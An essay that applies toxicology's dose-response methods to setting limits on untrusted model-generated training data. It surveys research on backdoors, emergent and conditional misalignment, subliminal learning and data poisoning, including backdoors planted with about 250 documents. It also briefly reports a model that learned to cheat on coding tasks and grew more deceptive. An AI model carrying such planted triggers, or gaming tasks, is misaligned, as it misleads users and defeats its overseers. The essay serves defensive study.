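# Setting limits on untrusted model-generated training data with toxicology's dose methods

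## The proposal and the toxicology behind it

Language models now write a growing share of the text used to train other large language models. This text is cheap to produce, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes a steadily shrinking pool of available data as one reason developers turn to it. Some of it contains plain errors. Some may carry problems that are harder to see, such as an unwanted tendency of the model that wrote it or a behaviour that an attacker planted. A developer with a batch of text from a model it does not fully trust has to decide how much of the batch to train on.

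Toxicologists have worked on a similar problem for decades. Food and water contain small amounts of harmful substances, nobody can remove them all, and regulators still have to set an acceptable intake. The proposal applies toxicologists' methods to untrusted data, meaning model-generated training data for which nobody has shown that both the generator and the handling are free of unwanted traits. A developer would measure how harm rises with the amount of bad data, find an amount at which the harm is still very small, and divide that amount by a safety margin.

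Banning untrusted data would be simpler than limiting it. US law took that approach to food additives with the Delaney Clause of 1958, which banned any additive that caused cancer in people or animals, at any dose. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, a Substack essay, recounts how the Food and Drug Administration invoked the clause against artificial sweeteners based on rat studies, and how critics objected that the rats' doses were unrealistic. A ban on untrusted data would have the further problem that much of the model-written text on the web is unlabeled, so developers who train on web pages can't avoid taking some in.

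### How toxicologists set a limit

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) follows a scheme that the National Research Council set out in 1983. Before then, according to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, federal agencies had drawn very different risk estimates from the same studies because each extrapolated in its own way. The 1983 report split the work into four steps: hazard identification, dose-response assessment, exposure assessment and risk characterisation.

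Hazard identification establishes which injuries or illnesses a substance can cause, and how good the evidence is. Controlled studies on people would give the best evidence, but most would be unethical, so much of the evidence comes from animal studies.

Dose-response assessment then relates the amount of the substance to the harm. Suppose a laboratory feeds groups of rats 0, 3, 10 or 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight each day, and only the 30 mg group shows more liver damage than the unexposed group. The 10 mg dose is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which the study detected no harm. It can serve as the reference point, the dose from which the assessor derives a limit (US agencies say "point of departure"). The assessor divides it by uncertainty factors, which allow for what the study did not cover. EPA's *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment*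 gives the usual factors as 10 for the difference between animals and people and another 10 for differences among people. Together they multiply to 100, so the limit is 0.1 mg per kilogram per day, or 7 mg a day for someone who weighs 70 kg. EPA puts the uncertainty of such a limit at perhaps an order of magnitude.

The NOAEL has to be one of the doses that the laboratory tried, and small studies tend to produce higher NOAELs because they miss more harm. The usual alternative is the benchmark dose (BMD). The assessor chooses in advance a small change in the harm, called the benchmark response (BMR) and generally between 1 and 10 percent, then fits a curve through all the results and reads off the dose at which the curve reaches that change. The cautious low end of that estimate, the BMDL, usually becomes the reference point. The idea is almost 40 years old, according to *Benchmark Dose Modelling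 in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), a report from Britain's Committee on Toxicity (COT). More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, call it scientifically more advanced than the NOAEL. They also say that the approach works, in principle, for any chemical that has a dose-response relationship for at least one endpoint, meaning the harm that the study measures. That condition matters for training data, and only experiments can show whether the harms of bad training data meet it.

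Exposure assessment estimates how much of a substance people take in. EPA considers both the typical person and the heavily exposed, at about the 90th percentile. If heavy consumers of the substance in the example take in 0.02 mg per kilogram per day, their exposure is a fifth of the limit.

Risk characterisation combines the results of the earlier steps. One way to express the result is the margin of exposure, the reference point divided by the actual exposure, which here is 10 divided by 0.02, or 500. The assessor also has to state the assumptions behind the figure and identify where the science ends and policy begins. Whoever manages the risk decides whether a margin of 500 is enough, and the 1983 report recommended keeping that decision separate from the measurement.

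The most questionable assumption in the example is that the substance has a threshold, a dose below which it does essentially nothing. Dividing by 100 makes sense if that is true. For carcinogens, EPA often assumes no threshold and draws a straight line from the reference point down to zero dose and zero response. If 10 mg had been the BMDL for a 10 percent rise in tumours, that line would give a risk of one in a thousand at 0.1 mg, the dose treated as acceptable after dividing by 100. EPA uses the straight line by default when it does not know enough about how a carcinogen works. Researchers do not know enough about how most training harms work either, so the same caution arguably applies to those harms.

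All of this requires a study of the substance. When none exists, assessors can instead use a threshold of toxicological concern (TTC), an intake below which they judge harm improbable for a whole class of untested chemicals.

The terms carry over to training data roughly as follows. Some match less closely than others, and the uncertainty factors have no agreed values.

| Term | For a chemical | For training data |
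|---|---|---|
| Contaminant | The harmful substance in food, water or air | The part of a training set that could cause the harm under assessment |
| Dose | Milligrams per kilogram per day | The amount of contaminant in a model's training, in a stated unit such as share of tokens (words or pieces of words) or number of documents |
| Dosing study | Groups of animals on different doses | Otherwise identical models that train on different doses |
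| Endpoint | Liver damage, for example | The rate of misaligned answers on a fixed set of prompts, for example |
| Benchmark response | A 10 percent rise in damage, say | One more misaligned answer per hundred, say |
| Uncertainty factors | Animals to people, one person to another | Test model to production model, for example |
| Exposure | What people take in | The amount of contaminant in the corpus that the developer plans to use |

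### The harms that bad training data can do

A language model's training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, developers train this base model further on a much smaller set of examples that shapes how it behaves. When one model writes training data for another, the first is called the teacher and the second the student. Most of the experiments behind the definitions below used fine-tuning, which takes far less compute to repeat than pretraining.

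A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) produced a student that responded in German to most prompts mentioning the name Michael and in English to the others. A tester who did not know the trigger would probably have missed the backdoor.

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows training on a narrow kind of bad data. A misaligned model acts against what its developers and users intend, for instance by giving harmful advice in response to an innocent question. In the standard case, from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers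 20 percent of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. In a variant called conditional misalignment, the bad behaviour appears only on prompts that resemble the bad training data, so a test with ordinary prompts can miss it, as it can miss a backdoor.

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from teacher to student through data that shows no sign of the trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), a teacher that preferred owls wrote only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers about 10 percent of the time, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such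 as 666. The effect occurs only when the teacher and student have the same base model or closely matched ones. It may also have a narrower cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Model collapse is a loss of quality or variety in models that learn from model-generated data, often over several generations. Common patterns displace rare ones, the next model learns from the less varied data, and the loss compounds. Xie and Hu contrast this with subliminal learning, which needs only one round of training and may pass on a harmless trait. A dosing study that trains one generation of students could therefore detect an inherited trait but reveal little about collapse.

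### Untrusted data, accidents and poisoning

Data can be untrusted for several reasons, and more than one can apply to the same batch. The developer may not know which model wrote it, as with text from web pages or from a dataset that someone else assembled. The developer may know that the model is bad, for example because tests revealed a problem after it had already written a million documents. The model may be sound but its output unchecked, so nobody knows how many of the answers are wrong. Or someone could have altered the text after the model wrote it.

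An untrusted batch may still contain no contaminant, because "untrusted" describes what the developer knows about the data, while "contaminant" refers to what is in it. The distinction is easy to apply to errors, since a checker can count wrong answers. It is much harder to apply to subliminal learning, because no single list of numbers from the owl-loving teacher looks any different from a clean one. The assessor may have to count everything that teacher wrote as contaminant. Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and data come from, as well as how a model behaves.

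Contamination can be accidental or deliberate (poisoning), and this matters as much as what the contaminant is. Nobody intends the harm in accidental contamination. Zech, in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, describes the general case, in which model-written text spreads through the online data that future models will train on. Cloud and colleagues describe a more specific case, in which a model that is misaligned before its alignment training is finished generates data that passes the misalignment on to later versions. In poisoning, an attacker designs the contaminant to do damage and usually to escape notice. Cloud and colleagues warn that someone could use subliminal learning this way, by manipulating text that developers later collect from the web.

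An assessor can reason about accidental contamination from samples and averages, as toxicologists do about chemicals, because neither adapts to the limit. Arsenic does not become more harmful in response to a drinking-water standard. But an attacker who learns the limit on contaminated training data can choose the most potent contaminant that fits under it. To assess poisoning, the assessor therefore has to ask what the worst contaminant within the limit could achieve, and a dosing study of ordinary bad data does not answer that.

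### How much of the proposal exists

Parts of the proposal already exist. Researchers have fitted dose-response curves to the results of training runs, and Xie and Hu offer rule-of-thumb caps on the synthetic share of a training set, from 10 percent or less for safety-critical tasks up to 90 percent for low-risk creative ones. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models a corpus as clean text with a fraction ε of poisoned text mixed in, and derives that the poison's influence grows as a power of training time. If that holds in practice, a limit on the fraction alone would leave out an important factor, training time.

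Toxicology's vocabulary has spread faster than its methods. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a "dose-response" for emergent misalignment, but it varies the kind of bad data, not the amount. The kinds are ordered by how openly harmful they are, from insecure code to reckless advice on extreme sports. A toxicologist would call this a comparison of four substances. The result also comes from a single random seed.

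Among regulators, China has come closest to a numerical limit. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since November 2025, requires providers of public AI services to sample each data source before and after collecting from it. If the first sample shows that more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", they must reject the source. The standard also bars commercial data whose supplier cannot vouch for its source, quality and safety, and it requires regular inspections for backdoors. But the 5 percent limit applies whether a person or a model wrote the content, and the clause does not derive the figure from any measured harm. A companion standard addresses model-generated text more directly. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications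 for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*, AI-generated samples in fine-tuning data should carry metadata about their origin. This would help with the unknown-generator problem, but it would not establish how much model-generated data is too much.

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* is probably the closest published argument for the whole idea. It recommends environmental health regulation as a model for AI policy, though it deals with people's exposure to AI systems, not with training data. It also raises the objection that the set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite, whereas AI models keep multiplying and a minor tweak can change how safe one is. This objection applies at least as strongly to training data. A rat study of arsenic stays useful for decades, but a dosing study on one model may be of little use for its successor a few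 months later.

No regulator or AI laboratory appears to have set a limit on untrusted data by the full toxicological procedure. An assessor would first choose which harm the limit should prevent and the unit for measuring the dose. The assessor would then run a dosing study, fit a curve to the results, and test the same data in the mixture that the real model will train on. The doses of interest may be too small to test, so the assessor would have to judge what happens below the tested range before dividing by uncertainty factors. Data sources that nobody has studied would need a generic threshold, modeled on the TTC. After that, someone would have to measure how much contaminant a real corpus holds, write the limit into a rule, and decide which harms have good enough evidence to support a limit.

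## Choosing which harm the limit should prevent

### The critical endpoint

Most harmful substances do more than one kind of damage, and each kind begins at its own dose. Before deriving a limit, a toxicologist has to choose one effect to guard against, called the critical endpoint. It is normally the relevant harm that appears at the lowest dose, because a limit low enough to prevent that harm should prevent the others too.

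In the rat study described earlier, liver damage appeared at 30 mg, so 10 mg served as the reference point. If the laboratory had also examined the rats' kidneys and found damage at 10 mg, the reference point would have dropped to 3 mg, and the limit would have dropped with it. If the kidneys were damaged at 10 mg but nobody examined them, the limit would be more than three times too high.

Some effects are irrelevant to setting a limit for people. Limonene, a compound in citrus peel, causes kidney tumours in male rats through a protein that people do not make, so assessors disregard those tumours. A change that is not itself an injury can still be relevant if it reliably comes before one. Regulators base limits for organophosphate pesticides on how much the pesticides block an enzyme that nerves need, because the blockage precedes the symptoms of poisoning. An effect can also be relevant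 if it harms only a few people. The US limit for nitrate in drinking water protects bottle-fed infants, although adults tolerate much more.

For training data, the choice of endpoint can change the tolerable dose by several orders of magnitude. Some measures of quality remain stable until a fifth or more of the training examples are model-written. But 250 poisoned documents, less than a thousandth of a percent of the largest model's training text, have been enough to plant a backdoor.

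### Model collapse

Most published caps on model-written data are meant to prevent model collapse. Whether collapse happens depends heavily on what developers do with their old data.

The simplest case is a straight line fitted to noisy points. The fitted line generates a new batch of points, with fresh noise, and the next line is fitted to those. If each batch replaces the one before, each new line keeps the previous line's error and adds its own, so after *n* generations the expected squared error is *n* times that of the first fit. If each batch is added to the old ones, the *n*th batch makes up only 1/*n* of the pool and moves the line only 1/*n* as far. The expected squared error then grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, and never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first fit. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves related results for linear regression and for fitting a bell curve, showing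 that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or developers keep the old data.

After a hundred generations of accumulation, 99 percent of the pool is synthetic and the error is still bounded. The synthetic share alone therefore cannot predict collapse, and a cap on it would limit synthetic data regardless of what the data contains. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that a broad class of statistical models can avoid collapse under standard assumptions, even as the real share shrinks towards zero. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another, and finds that a model can train only on synthetic data without collapsing if its source is stable. Xie and Hu write that collapse is inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data,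 but that seems to hold only for models that keep retraining on their own output.

Researchers also disagree about what collapse is. The accumulating line's error levels off at 64 percent above the first fit's, which counts as collapse if the term means a lasting loss of accuracy, but not if it means error that grows without bound. *Position* (2025) describes this confusion across the literature and asks researchers to state which kind of decline they measure. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) objects to averages over many training runs, since a developer usually trains a large model once. It says collapse occurs when the probability that the model's parameters end up at least a fixed distance from the true ones approaches 1 as the generations continue. For an assessor, these definitions are different endpoints, and those that concern what happens after infinitely many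 generations give no dose that a study could measure.

Xie and Hu give little evidence for the caps they propose. Besides their 10 percent cap for safety-critical tasks, they recommend 30 to 50 percent synthetic data for models that follow instructions, and they cite no experiment for any of these numbers. They also cite theoretical work showing that the safe share has an upper bound that depends on the task, but they do not derive their figures from it. They justify the 10 percent cap on the grounds that small shifts can grow across rounds of training, which supports a low cap but not 10 percent specifically.

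In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from the open Pythia family on five tasks, in about 300 training runs. An earlier version of the same model wrote between 0 and 50 percent of the examples, and nobody filtered its output. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which they studied most, scores at 10 and 20 percent did not differ significantly from scores at zero, but at 30 percent scores had fallen on all five tasks. They conclude that 10 to 20 percent is safe, with lower budgets for mathematics and code than for reading comprehension.

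The 20 percent dose in Du and colleagues' study is a NOAEL in toxicological terms, but performance may really decline at that dose. They describe performance there as within 3 percent of the baseline, which is true in percentage points. But the mathematics score fell from 24.1 to 22.8 and the code score from 18.9 to 17.6, relative losses of about 5 and 7 percent. If the benchmark response were a 5 percent relative loss, interpolating between the tested doses would give a benchmark dose of about 15 percent for code and 31 percent for reading comprehension. Code would be the critical endpoint because its benchmark dose would be the lowest of the five.

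However, using these numbers before someone repeats the work would be unwise. Du and colleagues give two different mathematics scores for the same condition, 30 percent synthetic data after one round: 19.3 in one table and 23.8 in another. This affects one of their main findings, that calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) worsens a round before accuracy does. If 19.3 is right, both worsened in the same round and calibration gave no early warning. Their formula for the safe share at each model size gives about 16 percent for the 12-billion-parameter model, but their text gives 27 percent. They also describe the original collapse experiments as work on images, although *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) points out that those experiments showed collapse in a language model, OPT-125m.

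It is also easy to mistake an optimum for a limit. Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, study linear regression in which each generation learns from a weighted average of fresh real labels, with weight *w*, and labels from the previous model, with weight 1 − *w*. For one common method of fitting, the part of the long-run error that comes from noise is proportional to

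c(*w*) = (*w*² + (1 − *w*)²) / (*w*(2 − *w*)).

This equals 1 when all the weight is on real labels. It falls to a minimum of about 0.62 when *w* is about 0.62, then rises, reaching 1 again when *w* is one-third and growing without bound as *w* approaches zero. Some synthetic data helps here because the previous model's labels carry information from earlier real data, which averages out some of the noise. Nutrients such as selenium have similar curves, since people need a little but a lot is poisonous. By this formula, the best mixture gives real labels about 62 percent of the weight, but a mixture does worse than real labels alone only when their weight drops below one-third. Nobody has shown that either figure applies to language models.

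### Wrong answers in fine-tuning data

Much model-written text is good, so its share of the training data is a crude measure of dose. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, counted wrong answers instead. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, in which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the answers were correct. They tested obvious and subtle errors separately in every field except code, which made 35 combinations, each run with three random seeds. A language model graded the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 questions in each field, and the researchers used a separate set of questions to measure misalignment.

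This is close to a proper dosing study, but its conclusions contradict one another. In the abstract, Ouyang and colleagues write that 10 to 25 percent incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance in the field but leaves moral alignment intact. In the results, they call the effect of the same doses on both "insignificant". In the discussion, they say dangerous and misaligned outputs rise by an order of magnitude at those doses, and in the conclusion they say even 10 percent causes a dramatic drop in both performance and safety. An assessor relying on the conclusion would find harm at the lowest dose tested, while one relying on the results would put the first clear harm above 50 percent, and above 75 percent for alignment. In the coding sets, mixing in wrong answers had no visible effect on moral alignment.

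The study also lacks a proper zero-dose control. The point that Ouyang and colleagues plot as "100 percent correct" is GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The control should be GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 correct answers, because fine-tuning can itself change a model. When toxicologists inject a substance dissolved in oil, they inject the control animals with oil alone, so that they don't mistake the effects of the injection for those of the substance. Without such a control, nobody can tell how much of the gap between the untuned model and the model fine-tuned on 90 percent correct data comes from the wrong answers.

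In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did include fully correct training sets, and models fine-tuned on them did not become misaligned. They also mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000 and tested each model with 44 questions that might draw out malicious or illegal suggestions. Misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health advice was subtly wrong, but only when 75 percent of the code was insecure. The proportion at which misalignment appeared therefore differed threefold between the two contaminants on the same test.

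Wang and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found a feature that responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. In the mixing experiments, the feature's activity rose substantially when only 5 percent of the data was bad, a dose at which the models still gave no misaligned answers.

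This rise in the feature's activity resembles the blocked enzyme in pesticide regulation. If an assessor accepts it as a precursor of harm, the lowest dose with an effect falls from 25 percent to 5 percent for health advice and from 75 percent to 5 percent for code. There is a reasonable case for accepting it, since the feature helps cause misalignment. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive. However, nobody has established how much activity is too much, and a small rise might never lead to harm.

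### Misalignment that ordinary questions miss

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that a score of zero can depend on how the questions are worded. They mixed the insecure code from the original emergent misalignment experiments with harmless chat, in proportions from 0 to 100 percent, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures. They trained at least three models per mixture and asked each model eight questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times per question. They repeated the questions with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

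| Insecure code in training | Test | GPT-4o, misaligned answers | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share up to 90% | Standard questions | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| 20% | Coding-style system prompt | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Coding-style system prompt | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Misalignment also appeared under the coding prompt when insecure code made up 5 percent of the training data, though Dubiński and colleagues report the rate only in a chart. The misaligned answers were as broad as in ordinary emergent misalignment, and the coding prompt only triggered them. Other coding cues, such as a note that the user is a Python programmer, also raised the rate.

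Suppose an assessor sets the benchmark response at one more misaligned answer per hundred. On the standard questions, GPT-4o never reached it with up to 90 percent insecure code in the mixture, so the reference point would be 90 percent. With the coding prompt, the rate of misaligned answers was 22.3 percent at a dose of 20 percent. If that rate rises in a straight line from zero, it reaches 1 percent at a dose of 0.9 percent. In a training set of 6,000 examples, the two reference points correspond to 5,400 and 54 insecure-code examples. Dividing both by the same uncertainty factors would leave the limits a hundredfold apart.

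The straight line is a guess, and it probably gives too high a limit. The rate barely rose between doses of 20 and 90 percent, so most of the increase happens at low doses, and a curve with that shape reaches a rate of 1 percent at a lower dose than a straight line does. A threshold somewhere below 5 percent, under which the data has no effect, would instead raise the dose needed to reach that rate.

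Even a contrived prompt, such as a request for life advice as a Python string, can be a reasonable basis for the limit. Few people make that particular request, but a developer who fine-tunes a model on code presumably expects people to use it for code, so prompts that resemble the bad data are also likely to be common in use. Where such prompts are rare, the nitrate example still applies, because regulators set that limit to protect the infants whom nitrate harms rather than the average person who drinks the water.

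Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with other data. They fine-tuned models on recipes in which the fish dishes contained something poisonous and the other dishes were safe. When 20 percent of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7 percent of prompts about being bored on a fishing trip and 4.3 percent of prompts about making a quick buck in the maritime industry. It gave none when the same questions didn't mention the sea. Its score on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, did not drop. In the main text, they report no misalignment on generic prompts at any dose, but their appendix shows some for GPT-4.1 even at 10 percent poisonous recipes. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, also became conditionally misaligned when fine-tuned on either insecure code or bad security advice.

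The data mixed with the insecure code may explain why Wang and colleagues saw misalignment on ordinary questions at 75 percent insecure code, while Dubiński and colleagues saw almost none at 90 percent. Wang and colleagues diluted the insecure code with good code, so the format gave no cue for when to misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues diluted it with chat, so a model could fit the data by misbehaving only around code, and it would then behave well on ordinary questions because they look like chat. The two teams also used different questions and graders, so this is only a likely explanation.

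Later training on clean data reduces misalignment, but a standard test can exaggerate the reduction. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples, and it still gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time under the coding prompt. That rate would pass a benchmark response of 1 percent, but it was ten times the rate on standard questions.

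They also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the bad training examples that makes the bad behaviour look requested. One dataset contained 3,000 harmless examples and 90 that had a distinctive formatting instruction and answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. After ordinary training on it, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31 percent of the time when a prompt contained that formatting instruction, and gave misaligned answers to 11 percent of the usual questions. The bad examples made up only 2.9 percent of the dataset, although training went through it seven times. Inoculation mostly suppressed the persona, but the rate rose to nearly 100 percent when the testers used the inoculation prompt again during testing. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

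The source of the bad data also mattered. In an experiment that again used an inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers. When tested with the same prompt, it gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time if it had written the wrong answers itself, and 21.6 percent if another model had. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar reduction with DeepSeek-V3.1, but not with a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a model's own output is safer to train on than another model's.

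An average over several questions can also hide differences in how individual questions respond to dose. Overall misalignment under the coding prompt rose steadily with the dose, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate dose and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training six models at each of three doses, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. An assessor who had chosen one of those questions as the endpoint could have found less harm at 90 percent than at 20 and drawn the wrong conclusion about which dose was safer. The assessor should therefore treat the set of questions as part of the endpoint and choose it before seeing any results.

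### The endpoints compared

The table gives the lowest dose, as a share of training examples, at which each experiment showed an effect. The contaminants differ, so the doses are not directly comparable across rows.

| Endpoint | Lowest dose with an effect | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on five tasks | 30% unfiltered model-written data | Pythia-6.9B | Du and colleagues |
| Quality of answers in four fields | 10% wrong answers, or over 50%, depending on the section of the paper | GPT-4o | Ouyang and colleagues |
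| Misaligned answers, standard questions | 75% insecure code, diluted with secure code | GPT-4o | Wang and colleagues |
| Misaligned answers, standard questions | 25% subtly wrong health advice | GPT-4o | Wang and colleagues |
| Activity of the "toxic persona" feature | 5% insecure code or wrong health advice | GPT-4o | Wang and colleagues |
| Misaligned answers, standard questions | Under 0.4% misaligned at every dose up to 90% insecure code, diluted with chat | GPT-4o | Dubiński and colleagues |
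| Misaligned answers, sea-themed questions | 10% poisonous recipes (lowest dose tested) | GPT-4o | Dubiński and colleagues |
| Misaligned answers, coding-style system prompt | 5% insecure code, diluted with chat | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Dubiński and colleagues |
| Misaligned answers, prompts in the bad examples' format | 2.9% Hitler-persona examples (only dose tested) | GPT-4.1 | Dubiński and colleagues |

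Misaligned answers appeared at the lowest doses in tests that imitated the bad data. The persona feature is the only other measure that responded at 5 percent. Insecure code raised it at the same dose at which misaligned answers appeared with the coding prompt. This makes it more plausible that the feature reflects a real harm that standard questions miss.

An assessor should therefore test on prompts that resemble the suspect data. One way is to rewrite standard questions using the topics, formats and system prompts found in the batch. A model trained without the batch should answer the same prompts, in case the rewording itself causes bad answers. Dubiński and colleagues warn that someone who doesn't know what the bad data looks like is unlikely to guess the cues. An assessor who has the batch can copy its features without knowing which examples are bad, but this is much harder when the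 suspect text is scattered through a web corpus. Copying features also won't find every cue, as the Hitler persona's response to an instruction against it shows.

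## Choosing the unit of dose: share, count or potency

The doses in the previous table are all shares of training examples. That unit works well enough when all the models in a study train on the same number of examples. But a limit also has to hold for training sets of other sizes, where a limit set as a share and one set as a count can differ by a factor of several hundred.

### Why toxicologists scale the dose

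Toxicologists usually state a dose per kilogram of body weight because the same amount spreads through more tissue in a larger body. Ten milligrams of a drug is 0.14 mg per kilogram for a 70 kg adult but 1 mg per kilogram for a 10 kg toddler. Toxicologists also state the dose per day because the body breaks substances down and excretes them, so a year's intake in one afternoon usually does far more damage than the same amount spread over the year. Cadmium stays in the kidneys for decades, so regulators limit weekly or monthly intake instead.

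The right unit of dose depends on how a substance does harm, so some limits aren't scaled to body weight. Food-safety agencies set reference doses for allergens such as peanut in total milligrams of protein, because a small amount can set off an immune reaction in a person of any size. Limits for irritant gases are usually set as a concentration in the air, because the damage happens where the gas touches the nose and lungs.

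A contaminant's percentage of the training set is most like the concentration of a substance in an animal's feed. To turn that concentration into a dose, a toxicologist multiplies it by the amount of feed the animal eats and divides by the animal's weight. For a language model, the training tokens are the feed, and the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, is closest to body weight. Developers who follow the "Chinchilla" rule, a 2022 estimate of the most efficient use of computing power, train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A contaminant that makes up 0.1 percent of their data therefore comes to about 0.02 tokens per parameter, whatever the model's size.

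Many developers now train for much longer than that. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount. For that model, 0.1 percent of the training data is about 0.21 tokens per parameter. Repetition complicates the dose further. Seven passes through the 90 Hitler-persona examples made 630 exposures.

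### Backdoors and the number of documents

For backdoors, the share is a poor unit. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on its Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each set and trained three models, with different random seeds, for every combination. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. They counted it as a success if perplexity (how unpredictable the text is) rose by more than 50.

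The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but it worked at every model size with 250, and perplexity had then risen by more than 200 by the end of training. In toxicological terms, 100 documents is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), which an assessor would still have to divide by uncertainty factors.

A constant count across model sizes could have come from two effects that cancel out. More clean text might dilute the poison while larger models, which can learn from fewer examples, respond to it more strongly. The runs with half and double the data help rule this out, because they changed the amount of clean text without changing the model. The results stayed similar, although those runs covered only a fourfold range of data.

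The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares that amount with a 0.1 percent cap, the share that earlier poisoning researchers assumed an attacker might control. The last row goes far beyond what Souly and colleagues tested, on the assumption that 250 documents would still be enough.

| Training set | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents that a 0.1% cap would admit | Multiple of 250 |
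|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600M model) | 0.0035% | About 7,100 | 29 |
| 260 billion tokens (13B model) | 0.00016% | About 155,000 | 620 |
| 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3 70B) | 0.0000028% | About 8.9 million | 36,000 |

A percentage cap therefore allows more untrusted documents as training sets grow. A developer could stay well under the cap and still admit hundreds of times the number that planted a backdoor.

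Souly and colleagues checked the result with a second backdoor, which switched a model's output from English to German. They resumed training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 percent. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples responded to the trigger at similar rates, whatever the share.

The count was also an imperfect unit. A model trains on examples in batches and updates its weights after each batch. It needed more poisoned examples to learn the behaviour when they made up half of a batch than when they made up a tenth. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour, which would make the number of poisoned updates a better unit than the number of documents. Most chemicals show the opposite pattern, with a concentrated dose usually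 doing more harm than a spread-out one. The choice between counting documents and counting updates matters little in pretraining, where 250 documents scattered at random would rarely share a batch.

Fine-tuning gave much the same picture. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and mixed the poisoned examples into sets of between 1,000 and 100,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, in which *n* is the size of the training set and β the number of poisoned examples:

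success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β).

Solving it for a success rate of 80 percent gives about 30 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000 and about 34 when *n* is 100,000, so a training set 100 times larger raises the necessary count by roughly a tenth. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data. But their experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the German backdoor also suggest that the count depends little on the size of the set. Success passed 80 percent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. That range is 5 to 9 percent of the smallest set and less than 0.1 percent of the largest.

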